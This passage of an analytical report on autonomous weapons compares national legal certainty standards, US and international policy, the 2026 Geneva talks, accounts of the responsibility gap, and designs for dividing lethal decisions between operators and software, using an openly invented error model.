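| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target |
| United Kingdom | No substantial doubt |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

Many lawyers reject the first standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number, a probability above 50%. In the earlier example where a missed threat would sink the ship, the cost formula allowed an attack on an aircraft with only a 10% chance of being an attack drone. None of these standards would plausibly permit that, so designers can't derive a lawful threshold from that formula alone.

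Sari thinks the required level of certainty should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of misidentifying the target, and that it is a mistake to look for one fixed level. His view resembles the cost model, in which the threshold for attacking is higher for a possible bus than for a possible van. It also makes a threshold set months before launch harder to defend, because the designers don't yet know what the advantage or the danger will be.

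Meeting a probability threshold doesn't remove the duty to check further. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that an aircraft is a lawful target, which is above Norway's minimum, and the operator could get a radio reply within 20 seconds. If the ship can safely wait, calling the aircraft is a feasible precaution, and firing at once could be unlawful despite the estimate.

### What American policy requires

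The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't specify when people must exercise it. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A person could make all of those decisions before activation.

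In a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said he saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually instead of with an autonomous function. He argued that human control could help an army protect civilians but should not be an end in itself. American diplomats took a similar position in a 2025 paper for the Geneva talks. According to Sari, they described an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can start and carry out every action needed to engage a target without an operator's intervention.

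The directive's main safeguard is the senior review, which non-exempt autonomous weapons must pass before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. They consider the weapon's design safeguards, testing and legal review, among other things. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

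These reviews can stop a dangerous weapon, but they don't decide particular cases. The directive comes closest to requiring referral to an operator in its rule on weapons that reach their limits, but that rule also allows the weapon to end the engagement instead. The 2023 revision dropped the clause on lost communications, one of the more specific limits on choosing new targets without an operator.

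The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, and apparently no new text had appeared by early October. The April targeting doctrine reportedly describes a future in which humans monitor actions that AI starts. It also leaves open when human judgement is exercised, and the Pentagon's response to that report covered only its present technologies. Monitoring could mean anything from approving each attack to holding a veto that operators rarely have time to use, so what the doctrine means in practice depends on rules that are not public.

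In a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the models for all lawful purposes.

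The two statements are closer on autonomous weapons than the quarrel suggests, but they would lead to different contracts. American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so "all lawful purposes" could include them if the department changed its mind. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that elected governments, not their suppliers, should set the limits on weapons, but this doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability.

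### Other governments

Britain has also resisted a rule requiring a person to decide each case. In statements from 2019 that Jensen quotes, the British government argued that human control comes from many safeguards throughout a weapon's life, from development to use. It thought direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable, and it saw no evidence that existing law was inadequate. On this view, people may exercise much of their judgement in advance, although how much depends on the operation and the weapon.

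According to Sari, Britain used a narrow meaning of "select" in 2018, when it argued that a weapon such as Phalanx can detect a target within parameters set by a person, but does not both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. The ICRC would say that Phalanx does select its targets. Two governments could therefore promise to keep humans in charge of selecting targets and still run identical weapons quite differently.

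Greece and Germany hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Their position is stronger in principle than Britain's, but it doesn't specify whether humans must exercise that control before launch, during the mission or both.

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described unacceptable weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these characteristics to be unacceptable, the definition would not cover an autonomous weapon with a working off switch. It would then exclude very few real designs and allow a good deal of judgement to be made in advance.

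Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Under that position, a state could require a person to approve every attack, or it could issue a mission order and leave the rest to software. Other states would also have no common standard for judging a weapon like the V2U.

### Defining the weapons in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. None of its five protocols covers autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts has tried to agree on what a new instrument might contain, and has spent much of its time debating the choice of a few verbs.

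In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. By November 2024 its draft covered systems able "to identify and/or select, and engage a target". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. The word was restored in December, and the draft of June 2026 covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in.

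States disagree about whether the definition should use "and" or "or" because the choice affects which weapons the rules cover. Some want "and" so that the rules do not cover weapons already in lawful use, such as homing missiles. Others fear that if the rules cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, a government could avoid them by adding a person who approves every target without looking. Sari shares this concern but thinks "or" would not solve it. He would define the weapons as those that select and engage targets, with "select" including identification, and then examine which tasks people do and which they leave to the machine.

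Under the June draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have set its target profile, however good those pre-set rules are. It doesn't count as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This exception is close to the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and has the same weakness, because the draft doesn't make clear whether a drone searching for one of the scattered tanks is still attacking a target that a person determined.

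The definition, like the American labels, classifies a whole system by what it *can* do, so any rules about particular cases would have to appear elsewhere in the instrument.

### The outcome of the 2026 review conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains possible elements of an international instrument but does not decide the instrument's legal form, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report. The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide what to do with those elements.

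In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They argued that experts had already clarified the main issues and that some states had used the convention's consensus rule to block progress. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

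The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The instrument could still be a binding protocol or a text with no legal force.

The choice of verb was again disputed. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. It reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article citing The Guardian, adds that Russia drew out the talks to prevent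 stricter limits. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, although its forces use drones with onboard guidance. Because the convention works by consensus, a few objections were enough to defeat the majority's proposal.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, called the mandate "watered-down". Nakamitsu's view has some basis, because the convention's member states have now agreed to write an instrument after more than ten years of discussing whether to. The campaigners are also right that a two-year process with no agreed outcome could end in another extension.

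Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, expects the next two years to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. That distinction may not settle the dispute over advance judgement. States could agree to ban weapons that nobody can predict or stop and still disagree about whether a commander may authorise a type of target for the next six hours without a person looking at each one. Until they agree on more, each government's lawyers will answer that question for its own forces under existing law. A binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States, which both have autonomous weapons, opposed such a protocol.

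## Who is responsible when a shared decision kills the wrong people?

People may have to answer for an attack afterwards, whatever the law requires before it, and a hybrid targeting policy spreads the decision among several of them. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for enemy tanks. The drone finds a bulldozer clearing rubble from a road and attacks it, killing its civilian driver. This death could have come about in three ways.

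The pre-set rule may have been too broad. The target profile was "large tracked vehicle with a hot engine", the sensors measured the bulldozer correctly, and the drone attacked because the bulldozer fitted the profile.

Alternatively, the profile covered only tanks, but the onboard classifier misidentified the bulldozer as a tank with 99% confidence. The policy referred cases to the operator only when confidence was below 95%, so the operator never saw this one.

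Or the software reported a tank with 70% confidence and referred the case to the operator, who looked at a blurred image labelled "tank" and approved the attack after ten seconds.

### What each person knew and could have changed

| | Broad rule | Confident classifier | Hurried approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writer | Could have checked which civilian vehicles fit the profile | Could have required referral near roads and villages | Could have required a second view before approval |
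| Commander | Could have asked who was using heavy machinery in the valley | Could have asked how the software performed on such machinery | Could have given the operator fewer cases |
| Operator | Could have stopped the attack only if watching, with a working link | Could have stopped the attack only if watching, with a working link | Could have refused or asked for more time |
| Developer | Could have warned that the sensors do not separate tanks from bulldozers | Could have trained and tested the software on bulldozers | Could have designed a display that made the doubt obvious |
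| State | Could have reviewed the profile before issuing it | Could have paid for independent tests | Could have trained and hired more operators |

It is harder to establish what these people knew, because each may have had only some of the relevant facts. The rule-writer knew that the profile covered bulldozers but not that villagers were repairing the road. The commander had seen the roadworks on a map but had never read the profile closely. In the case where the classifier was confident, the developer may have known that the training set held thousands of tanks and a dozen bulldozers, while the commander received a single accuracy figure. The operator knew that the image was poor, but perhaps not that the software had often confused tanks and bulldozers.

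The state is in the best position to combine what the soldiers and the developer know, because it employs the soldiers and buys the software. But if it never asks the developer for the test results, there may be nobody who knows enough to prevent the wrong people from being killed.

### The responsibility gap

Better communication might solve the problem of scattered knowledge. Some philosophers see a deeper problem, where everyone did their job but nobody is responsible for what the machine does. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

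Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who has control. People who use a candle normally and burn down their house are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

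A machine that keeps learning during use disrupts this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so its designers must allow them. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with responsibility for them.

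This argument applies best to adaptive weapons. If the developers froze the drone's software before launch, nothing in the valley changed it, and they could have shown it pictures of bulldozers beforehand. But Matthias thinks that even an ordinary neural network is partly outside its maker's control, since people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. He also rejects an appeal to statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't settle who is responsible when one of the others fails.

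Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about the risk, or the machine may have learned from experience and made choices they could not predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
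- The commander accepted the risk by sending the aircraft. Sparrow thinks this is a fair basis for blame when an artillery shell lands off target, but not when a machine really chooses its own targets.
- The machine cannot take the blame, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are too young to be fully responsible for it. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because the dead and their relatives are owed at least that much respect. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because it would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who took the blame.

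Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He concedes that the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A classifier that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank has no purposes of its own, so its error is much more like a shell going astray than a decision to kill prisoners.

He also thinks that requiring an operator to approve each attack would avoid his dilemma for some time, until the pace of combat and the weakness of data links push people out of the decision. But he doubts that approval fully solves the problem even while it lasts. A fighter pilot may make the final decision and still depend on software that turns radar signals into symbols for friends and enemies. If a symbol is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. In referral, the operator who saw the label "tank" is in a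 similar position.

### Can the commander answer for the launch?

The usual reply is that the commander can be responsible without having predicted this particular death. The commander had full control over the decision to launch an error-prone weapon in that valley on that day. Suppose tests showed that 1% of the drone's attacks would hit the wrong kind of vehicle, and the commander ordered 200 attacks. The commander should have expected about two wrongful attacks, without knowing which they would be, and is responsible for accepting that risk. If the true rate was 5%, about ten attacks would be wrongful, and the commander would share the blame for the additional eight only if there was some reason to doubt the tests.

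This is a good answer to Sparrow for present weapons, but it assumes that commanders understand what they are launching. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss the argument that an army keeps enough control if its commanders follow a proper targeting procedure. They agree that a person can control an attack from a distance and well in advance. But they cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained. An official procedure can't guarantee that commanders are able to assess all this.

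Another reply is that someone could volunteer to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. A general who had made that promise would have a strong reason to ask how the machines handle objects such as bulldozers. But accepting blame may not make a person deserve it. A criminal court also couldn't convict the general on the promise alone, because it would still need proof of what the general knew and intended.

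### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is clearly responsible, people may still blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

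One of her examples is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on another reading. It misled them, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a blocked pipe, and the designers had given the operators a poor picture of the reactor.

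In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish reports that Airbus, the manufacturer, knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so a failure during the handover can only be attributed to the pilot.

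Referral can create the same arrangement. In the hurried approval, the classifier marked the case as uncertain and referred it to the operator, as its designers intended. If they count only the cases it settles by itself, its test record will show no error for this one. The operator gets the hardest cases and little time to check them. After the driver's death, the operator's approval is the clearest evidence of a decision.

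But blame doesn't always fall on the operator. Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Patients' complaints of pain were the only sign technicians had that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. An army is therefore more likely to create one if it names the operator on the day of a strike than if it waits for an investigation.

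Elish studies public blame in civilian accidents, so her cases don't establish how often courts or armed forces treat operators unfairly. The official inquiries into the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, for instance, looked well beyond the crew. Operators are also sometimes rightly blamed. If the operator who approved the attack on the bulldozer had a second camera and two free minutes but used neither, that operator deserves much of the blame. If the operator had only the one image and another case was already waiting, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

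### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control, because that person may lack the information or the options to change the outcome. They set two necessary conditions for such control, which can be used to judge a system before anyone dies.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts had been different, the system should have behaved differently. In their example, a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow that appeared in most wolf pictures fails this test, because it would have identified a husky in snow as a wolf. "System" here includes the people who operate it, and the relevant reasons may belong to designers or lawmakers as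 well as to the operator.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. The same person has to meet both parts. If the programmers know the software's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, and it can arise even when no machine involved learns during use.

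With the *broad rule*, tracking fails even though the software made no mistake. The commander's reason for attacking was to destroy tanks, but the drone responded only to tracks and heat, and would have attacked any bulldozer. The death still traces to the rule-writer if that person knew that the profile covered civilian machinery, knew where the army would use it, and expected to answer for the results. It may not trace to anyone if the rule-writer drafted the profile for a desert and the commander reused it in an inhabited valley without reading it.

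In the *confident classifier* case, the system failed to respond to a fact that mattered, but one error doesn't prove that it fails the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold of reliability. If the software mistakes one bulldozer in 10,000 for a tank, it might pass, but if it mistakes every bulldozer whose blade is raised for a tank, it has learned the wrong feature. Tracing is most doubtful in this case, because knowledge of the software can easily stay with the developer while responsibility for using it falls to the commander. An army could reduce this risk by having one officer study the test results, including the failures, and then sign for the deployment.

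In the *hurried approval* case, tracking depends on whether the operator would have refused if the image had shown a bulldozer more clearly. The operator probably expected to answer for the decision but may not have understood the software's weaknesses, so may meet only half of the tracing condition. A commander who knew about those weaknesses and the ten seconds operators had per case could meet both halves.

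The two conditions are useful for finding faults in a policy, but they can't determine guilt, and a lawyer would ask different questions about the same death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander who deliberately uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant and how much reliability is enough.

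### Crimes and commanders

A civilian's death is not in itself a war crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in a SIPRI report, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that people could be criminally responsible if they develop or use an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. In the valley, the rule-writer, the developer and the operator all meant to destroy tanks, so they probably committed no war crime, however careless they were. That would change if the rule-writer had chosen the broad profile in order to destroy the villagers' machinery.

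Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough to convict someone. If it is, a court might convict a commander who ignored a warning about bulldozers, or an operator who approved cases without looking at them. Bo and colleagues add that neglecting precautions in attack is not in itself a crime under international law. A military court might still punish carelessness under national law.

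*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't cover the classifier's error. It could cover the operator's hurried approval only if the operator's conduct was itself criminal. Commanders are also directly responsible for any unlawful orders they give, but on a separate legal basis.

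Suppose the commander learns after the first death that the profile fits bulldozers, and launches the drone again the next morning without changing anything. If the drone kills a second person, the commander can no longer claim not to have known about the risk. But a conviction may still depend on whether recklessness is enough, unless another bulldozer was almost certain to be in the drone's path.

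### States and compensation

*State responsibility* suits shared decisions better. A state is responsible when someone whose conduct the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. Bo and colleagues explain that fault does not have to be proved unless the particular obligation requires it. The rules cover a weapon's development as well as its use, and they allow for many people carrying out a state's duties at different stages. A tribunal would not have to decide whether the rule-writer or the commander was more to blame, because both acted for the state. A private developer's conduct might be harder to attribute to the state, but the state still chose to use the software.

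This is the strongest legal reply to the responsibility gap, but it is incomplete because the law requires only feasible precautions. If the army narrowed the profile, tested the software on bulldozers and gave the operator enough time, the state may have broken no rule even though the driver died. Bo and colleagues say the law is unsettled on when an unintended harmful incident amounts to a breach.

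State responsibility also doesn't fully meet Sparrow's moral demand. He thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were, and a judgment against a government might establish neither. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* finds difficulties with accountability throughout a weapon's life cycle and argues for a mechanism to assign it.

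A state that has committed a breach must make reparation, which can include compensation. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque software and obscured command responsibility threaten victims' right to a remedy, because victims cannot tell who the perpetrator is or how the decision was made. This argument is more convincing for criminal trials than for compensation, because the driver's family could claim against a state without identifying the person who made the mistake. They would need to establish whose drone it was and that its use broke the law, and they may still fail because the army holds most of the evidence.

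Governments can also pay without admitting a breach, as the United States did in 1996 for people killed on Iran Air 655. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A similar fund for civilians killed by mistake would help the driver's family even if every soldier had acted properly. It would do less to prevent further deaths if the money came from a central budget and nobody had to correct the profile.

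### What the records can establish

Any of these legal routes needs evidence, and each part of a hybrid policy can leave a different kind.

| Part of the policy | Records it can leave | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-set rules | Each version of the target profile, its author, the legal review and the commander's signature | Whether anyone thought about bulldozers or read the profile before signing |
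| Onboard judgement | The sensor image, the reported class and confidence, the threshold and the software version | Why the software confused the two vehicles, or who was inside |
| Operator | What the screen showed, how long the case was open and what the operator chose | Whether the operator checked anything, or would have refused with more time |

Bo and colleagues think digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace an attack to the people behind it, while opaque software could make it harder. They add that the practical effect of autonomous weapons on tracing is not well understood.

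If the army has kept the image and the exact version of the software, investigators can rerun the classifier on that image and test it on other bulldozers in different light and from different angles. This could reveal whether the error was isolated or part of a pattern that the developer should have found. If the software was learning during the mission, they would need a copy from the moment of the attack. Much of this evidence may not survive, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks and a jammed link may stop it from sending data back first.

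The operator's log can also point to causes beyond the operator. If it lists 360 cases referred in one hour, the operator had an average of ten seconds for each, and investigators can ask who set that workload. If the log held only the case under investigation, it would show who gave a hasty approval but not the workload at the time.

Uneven records of this kind can themselves produce a moral crumple zone. A computer can automatically log the second an operator approved an attack, but the decision to employ one operator instead of three may appear only in the minutes of a budget meeting, if at all. An army could partly correct this by recording with each approval the operator's caseload at the time, any known equipment faults and the name of the person who authorised the staffing. It would also have to record attacks that no operator reviewed, or investigators would have little evidence about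 the confident classifier.

States have a legal reason to preserve this material. In a summary for the ICRC (2023), the SIPRI researchers point out that Additional Protocol I and customary law both require states to prevent and suppress violations of IHL. An army that cannot reconstruct why its drone attacked a bulldozer will struggle to tell whether a violation occurred, and may use the same profile, software or work schedule in its next operation.

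## How do the main ways of dividing the decision compare?

An army can divide lethal decisions in five main ways. It can require an operator's *approval of every attack*, or let the weapon attack within pre-set rules subject to an operator's *veto*. With *referral of uncertain cases*, the software decides when its confidence is high and otherwise refers the decision to an operator. With *division by target type*, people decide beforehand which types the software may attack by itself and which always go to an operator. Under *full advance authorisation*, a commander sets the target profile, area and duration, and nobody reviews anything after activation.

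The designs would treat the three objects near the ship in the strait differently. Suppose the software is almost certain about the missile, 80% sure that the aircraft is an attack drone, and almost certain that the boat is a fishing boat.

| Design | Missile | Aircraft | Fishing boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Fires if the operator agrees | Fires if the operator agrees | Holds fire without asking |
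| Veto | Fires unless the operator stops it | Fires unless the operator stops it | Holds fire without asking |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Fires | Asks the operator | Holds fire without asking |
| Division by target type | Fires | Asks the operator, if the policy lists aircraft | Asks the operator |
| Full advance authorisation | Fires | Fires, if 80% is above the threshold | Holds fire without asking |

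Only division by target type refers the decision about the boat to the operator. The software doesn't recommend attacking a boat it identifies as a fishing boat, so the operator would have nothing to approve even if every attack required approval. This is harmless if the crew are fishing, but dangerous if they are bringing explosives alongside. The policy on the invented ship therefore divides decisions by target type and also refers uncertain cases to the operator.

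### Five levels of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, rank designs on a scale that they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
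4. Software selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

Approval of every attack is level 3, veto is level 4 and full advance authorisation is level 5. Referral of uncertain cases and division by target type use level 3 for some cases and level 4 or 5 for others.

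Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, argue that human control should stop malfunctions from harming civilians, keep someone criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They doubt that any one level of human control can serve these purposes for every weapon. They think the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which locates human control in the planning of an attack, is too permissive because it can work for objectives that planners already know about but helps little with targets that turn up during the mission. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, since it would cover Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets and shells.

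They propose that levels 1 and 2 should be the default, and that states should permit levels with less human control only through internationally agreed exceptions. This is stricter than the usual demand for a human in the loop, because an operator who approves a single recommendation meets that demand but reaches only level 3. At level 2, the operator has to compare targets, which probably makes it harder to approve an attack without thinking, though the software still draws up the list of targets.

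Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against unoccupied objects and its surroundings are simple enough, a human must supervise it with a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also accept level 3 for planned strikes, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They might accept it for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of more human control.

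They rule out level 5. Limits on area and time make a weapon acceptable only if they are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target. A salvo of homing missiles fired at one particular line of tanks would be acceptable, even if the missiles coordinate which tank each one hits. The Harpy would not be acceptable. Its newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for radars for up to nine hours, and in that time an enemy could drive a mobile radar up to a school.

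The exceptions have changed between versions of the proposal. An earlier report, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, would have allowed a human veto for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, even if the attacking objects carried people. Under that wording, the ship might rely on a veto against a crewed fast boat, but under the 2021 wording it could do so only against objects such as missiles and uncrewed drones.

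The earlier report also requires software to explain its recommendations in terms operators can understand. It acknowledges that deep neural networks mostly can't do this, and concludes that weapons which fail the requirement are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude much learned recognition software, even where a person approves every attack.

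Amoroso and Tamburrini differ from the ICRC mainly over weapons that no rule mentions. Under the ICRC's proposal, states could use a new kind of autonomous weapon within certain limits, provided it was predictable and didn't target people. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's, a human would have to choose every target until states agreed on an exception. Their default guards better against weapons nobody foresaw, but even Phalanx would need an exception as soon as the rule took effect, and states haven't agreed on any yet.

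### One weapon under several designs

An army doesn't settle this choice when it buys a weapon, because the same hardware could be used at several levels. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones are an example. According to Just Security, they connect through Anduril's Lattice software, which lets them recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. If an operator makes the final call on each target, as Anduril's chief executive reportedly described in 2023, the drones are being used at level 3. Anduril's phrase "operator on the loop" describes level 4. Since the drones can reportedly carry out the whole mission, an army could also use them at level 5 if it stopped supervising them, or at level 2 if its operators chose from a list of the targets found.

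Workload can also reduce human control without any change of policy. Anduril describes teams of drones under a single operator. If 20 drones each reported a possible target every three minutes, that operator would receive 400 reports an hour and have nine seconds for each. The rules would still require approval, but the operator could do little more than accept the software's choices.

Britain adapted its Brimstone missile to allow more human control. In one mode, the missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier version worked only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had existing missiles modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the kill-box mode as a borderline case,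 because the missile can't loiter and its operator must already believe there are targets in the box. They still wouldn't make an exception for it, since nobody has chosen the particular vehicle it hits.

### A model with 1,000 contacts

Comparing the designs by their mistakes requires error rates, but no army appears to have published any for a fielded weapon. Some developers may never collect them. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, surveyed ten officials working on military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The figures below are therefore invented and show only how the designs respond to different conditions.

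Suppose a system classifies 1,000 contacts in a day. The software is wrong on 1% of the 900 clear contacts and 20% of the 100 hard ones. Operators who review contacts properly are wrong on 10% of the hard ones and do no better than the software on the clear ones. They have time to review 120 contacts properly, and they accept the software's answer on any others that reach them.

| Policy | Contacts sent to operators | Errors on clear contacts | Errors on hard contacts | Total errors |
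|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Approval of everything, with every recommendation accepted | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Referral of the 100 hard contacts | 100 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Referral of one target type (60 hard contacts, 40 clear) | 100 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Referral of the hard contacts and 300 clear ones | 400 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Referral of the hard contacts, half fail, weapon holds | 50 arrive | 9 | 5, with 50 undecided | 14, with 50 undecided |
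| Referral of the hard contacts, half fail, machine decides | 50 arrive | 9 | 15 | 24 |

Full advance authorisation gives the same 29 errors as the machine alone, and so does a veto that nobody has time to use. Requiring operators to approve every contact also gives 29 if they are so overloaded that they accept every recommendation. This is a pessimistic assumption, but even if the operators properly reviewed 120 of the 1,000 contacts at random, they would reach only about 12 hard ones and prevent about one error.

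Referring the hard contacts to operators prevents ten errors, because the operators can concentrate on the cases where they do better than the software. Of the 19 errors that remain, nine are on clear contacts that no human sees, so even operators who never made a mistake could not bring the total below nine.

A more cautious rule that refers another 300 contacts makes the result worse, because the operators can review only 120 of the 400 referrals. If they pick those 120 at random, they reach only about 30 of the hard ones. Reviewing the hardest contacts first could bring the errors back to 19, but then the extra referrals would achieve almost nothing.

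If half the referrals fail, for example because of jamming, the result depends on the default action. Holding fire appears to give the fewest errors in the table only because it leaves 50 contacts undecided, and any real attackers among them may get through.

### What changes the ranking

The totals count wrongful engagements and missed threats equally, so a lower total can mean more harm. If all the software's errors are missed threats and all the operators' errors are wrongful engagements, the earlier illustrative weights (20 for a missed threat, 100 for a wrongful engagement) give 580 units of harm for the machine alone and 1,180 for referral, although referral makes ten fewer errors. Even if only three of the operators' ten errors were wrongful engagements, referral would still cause slightly more harm.

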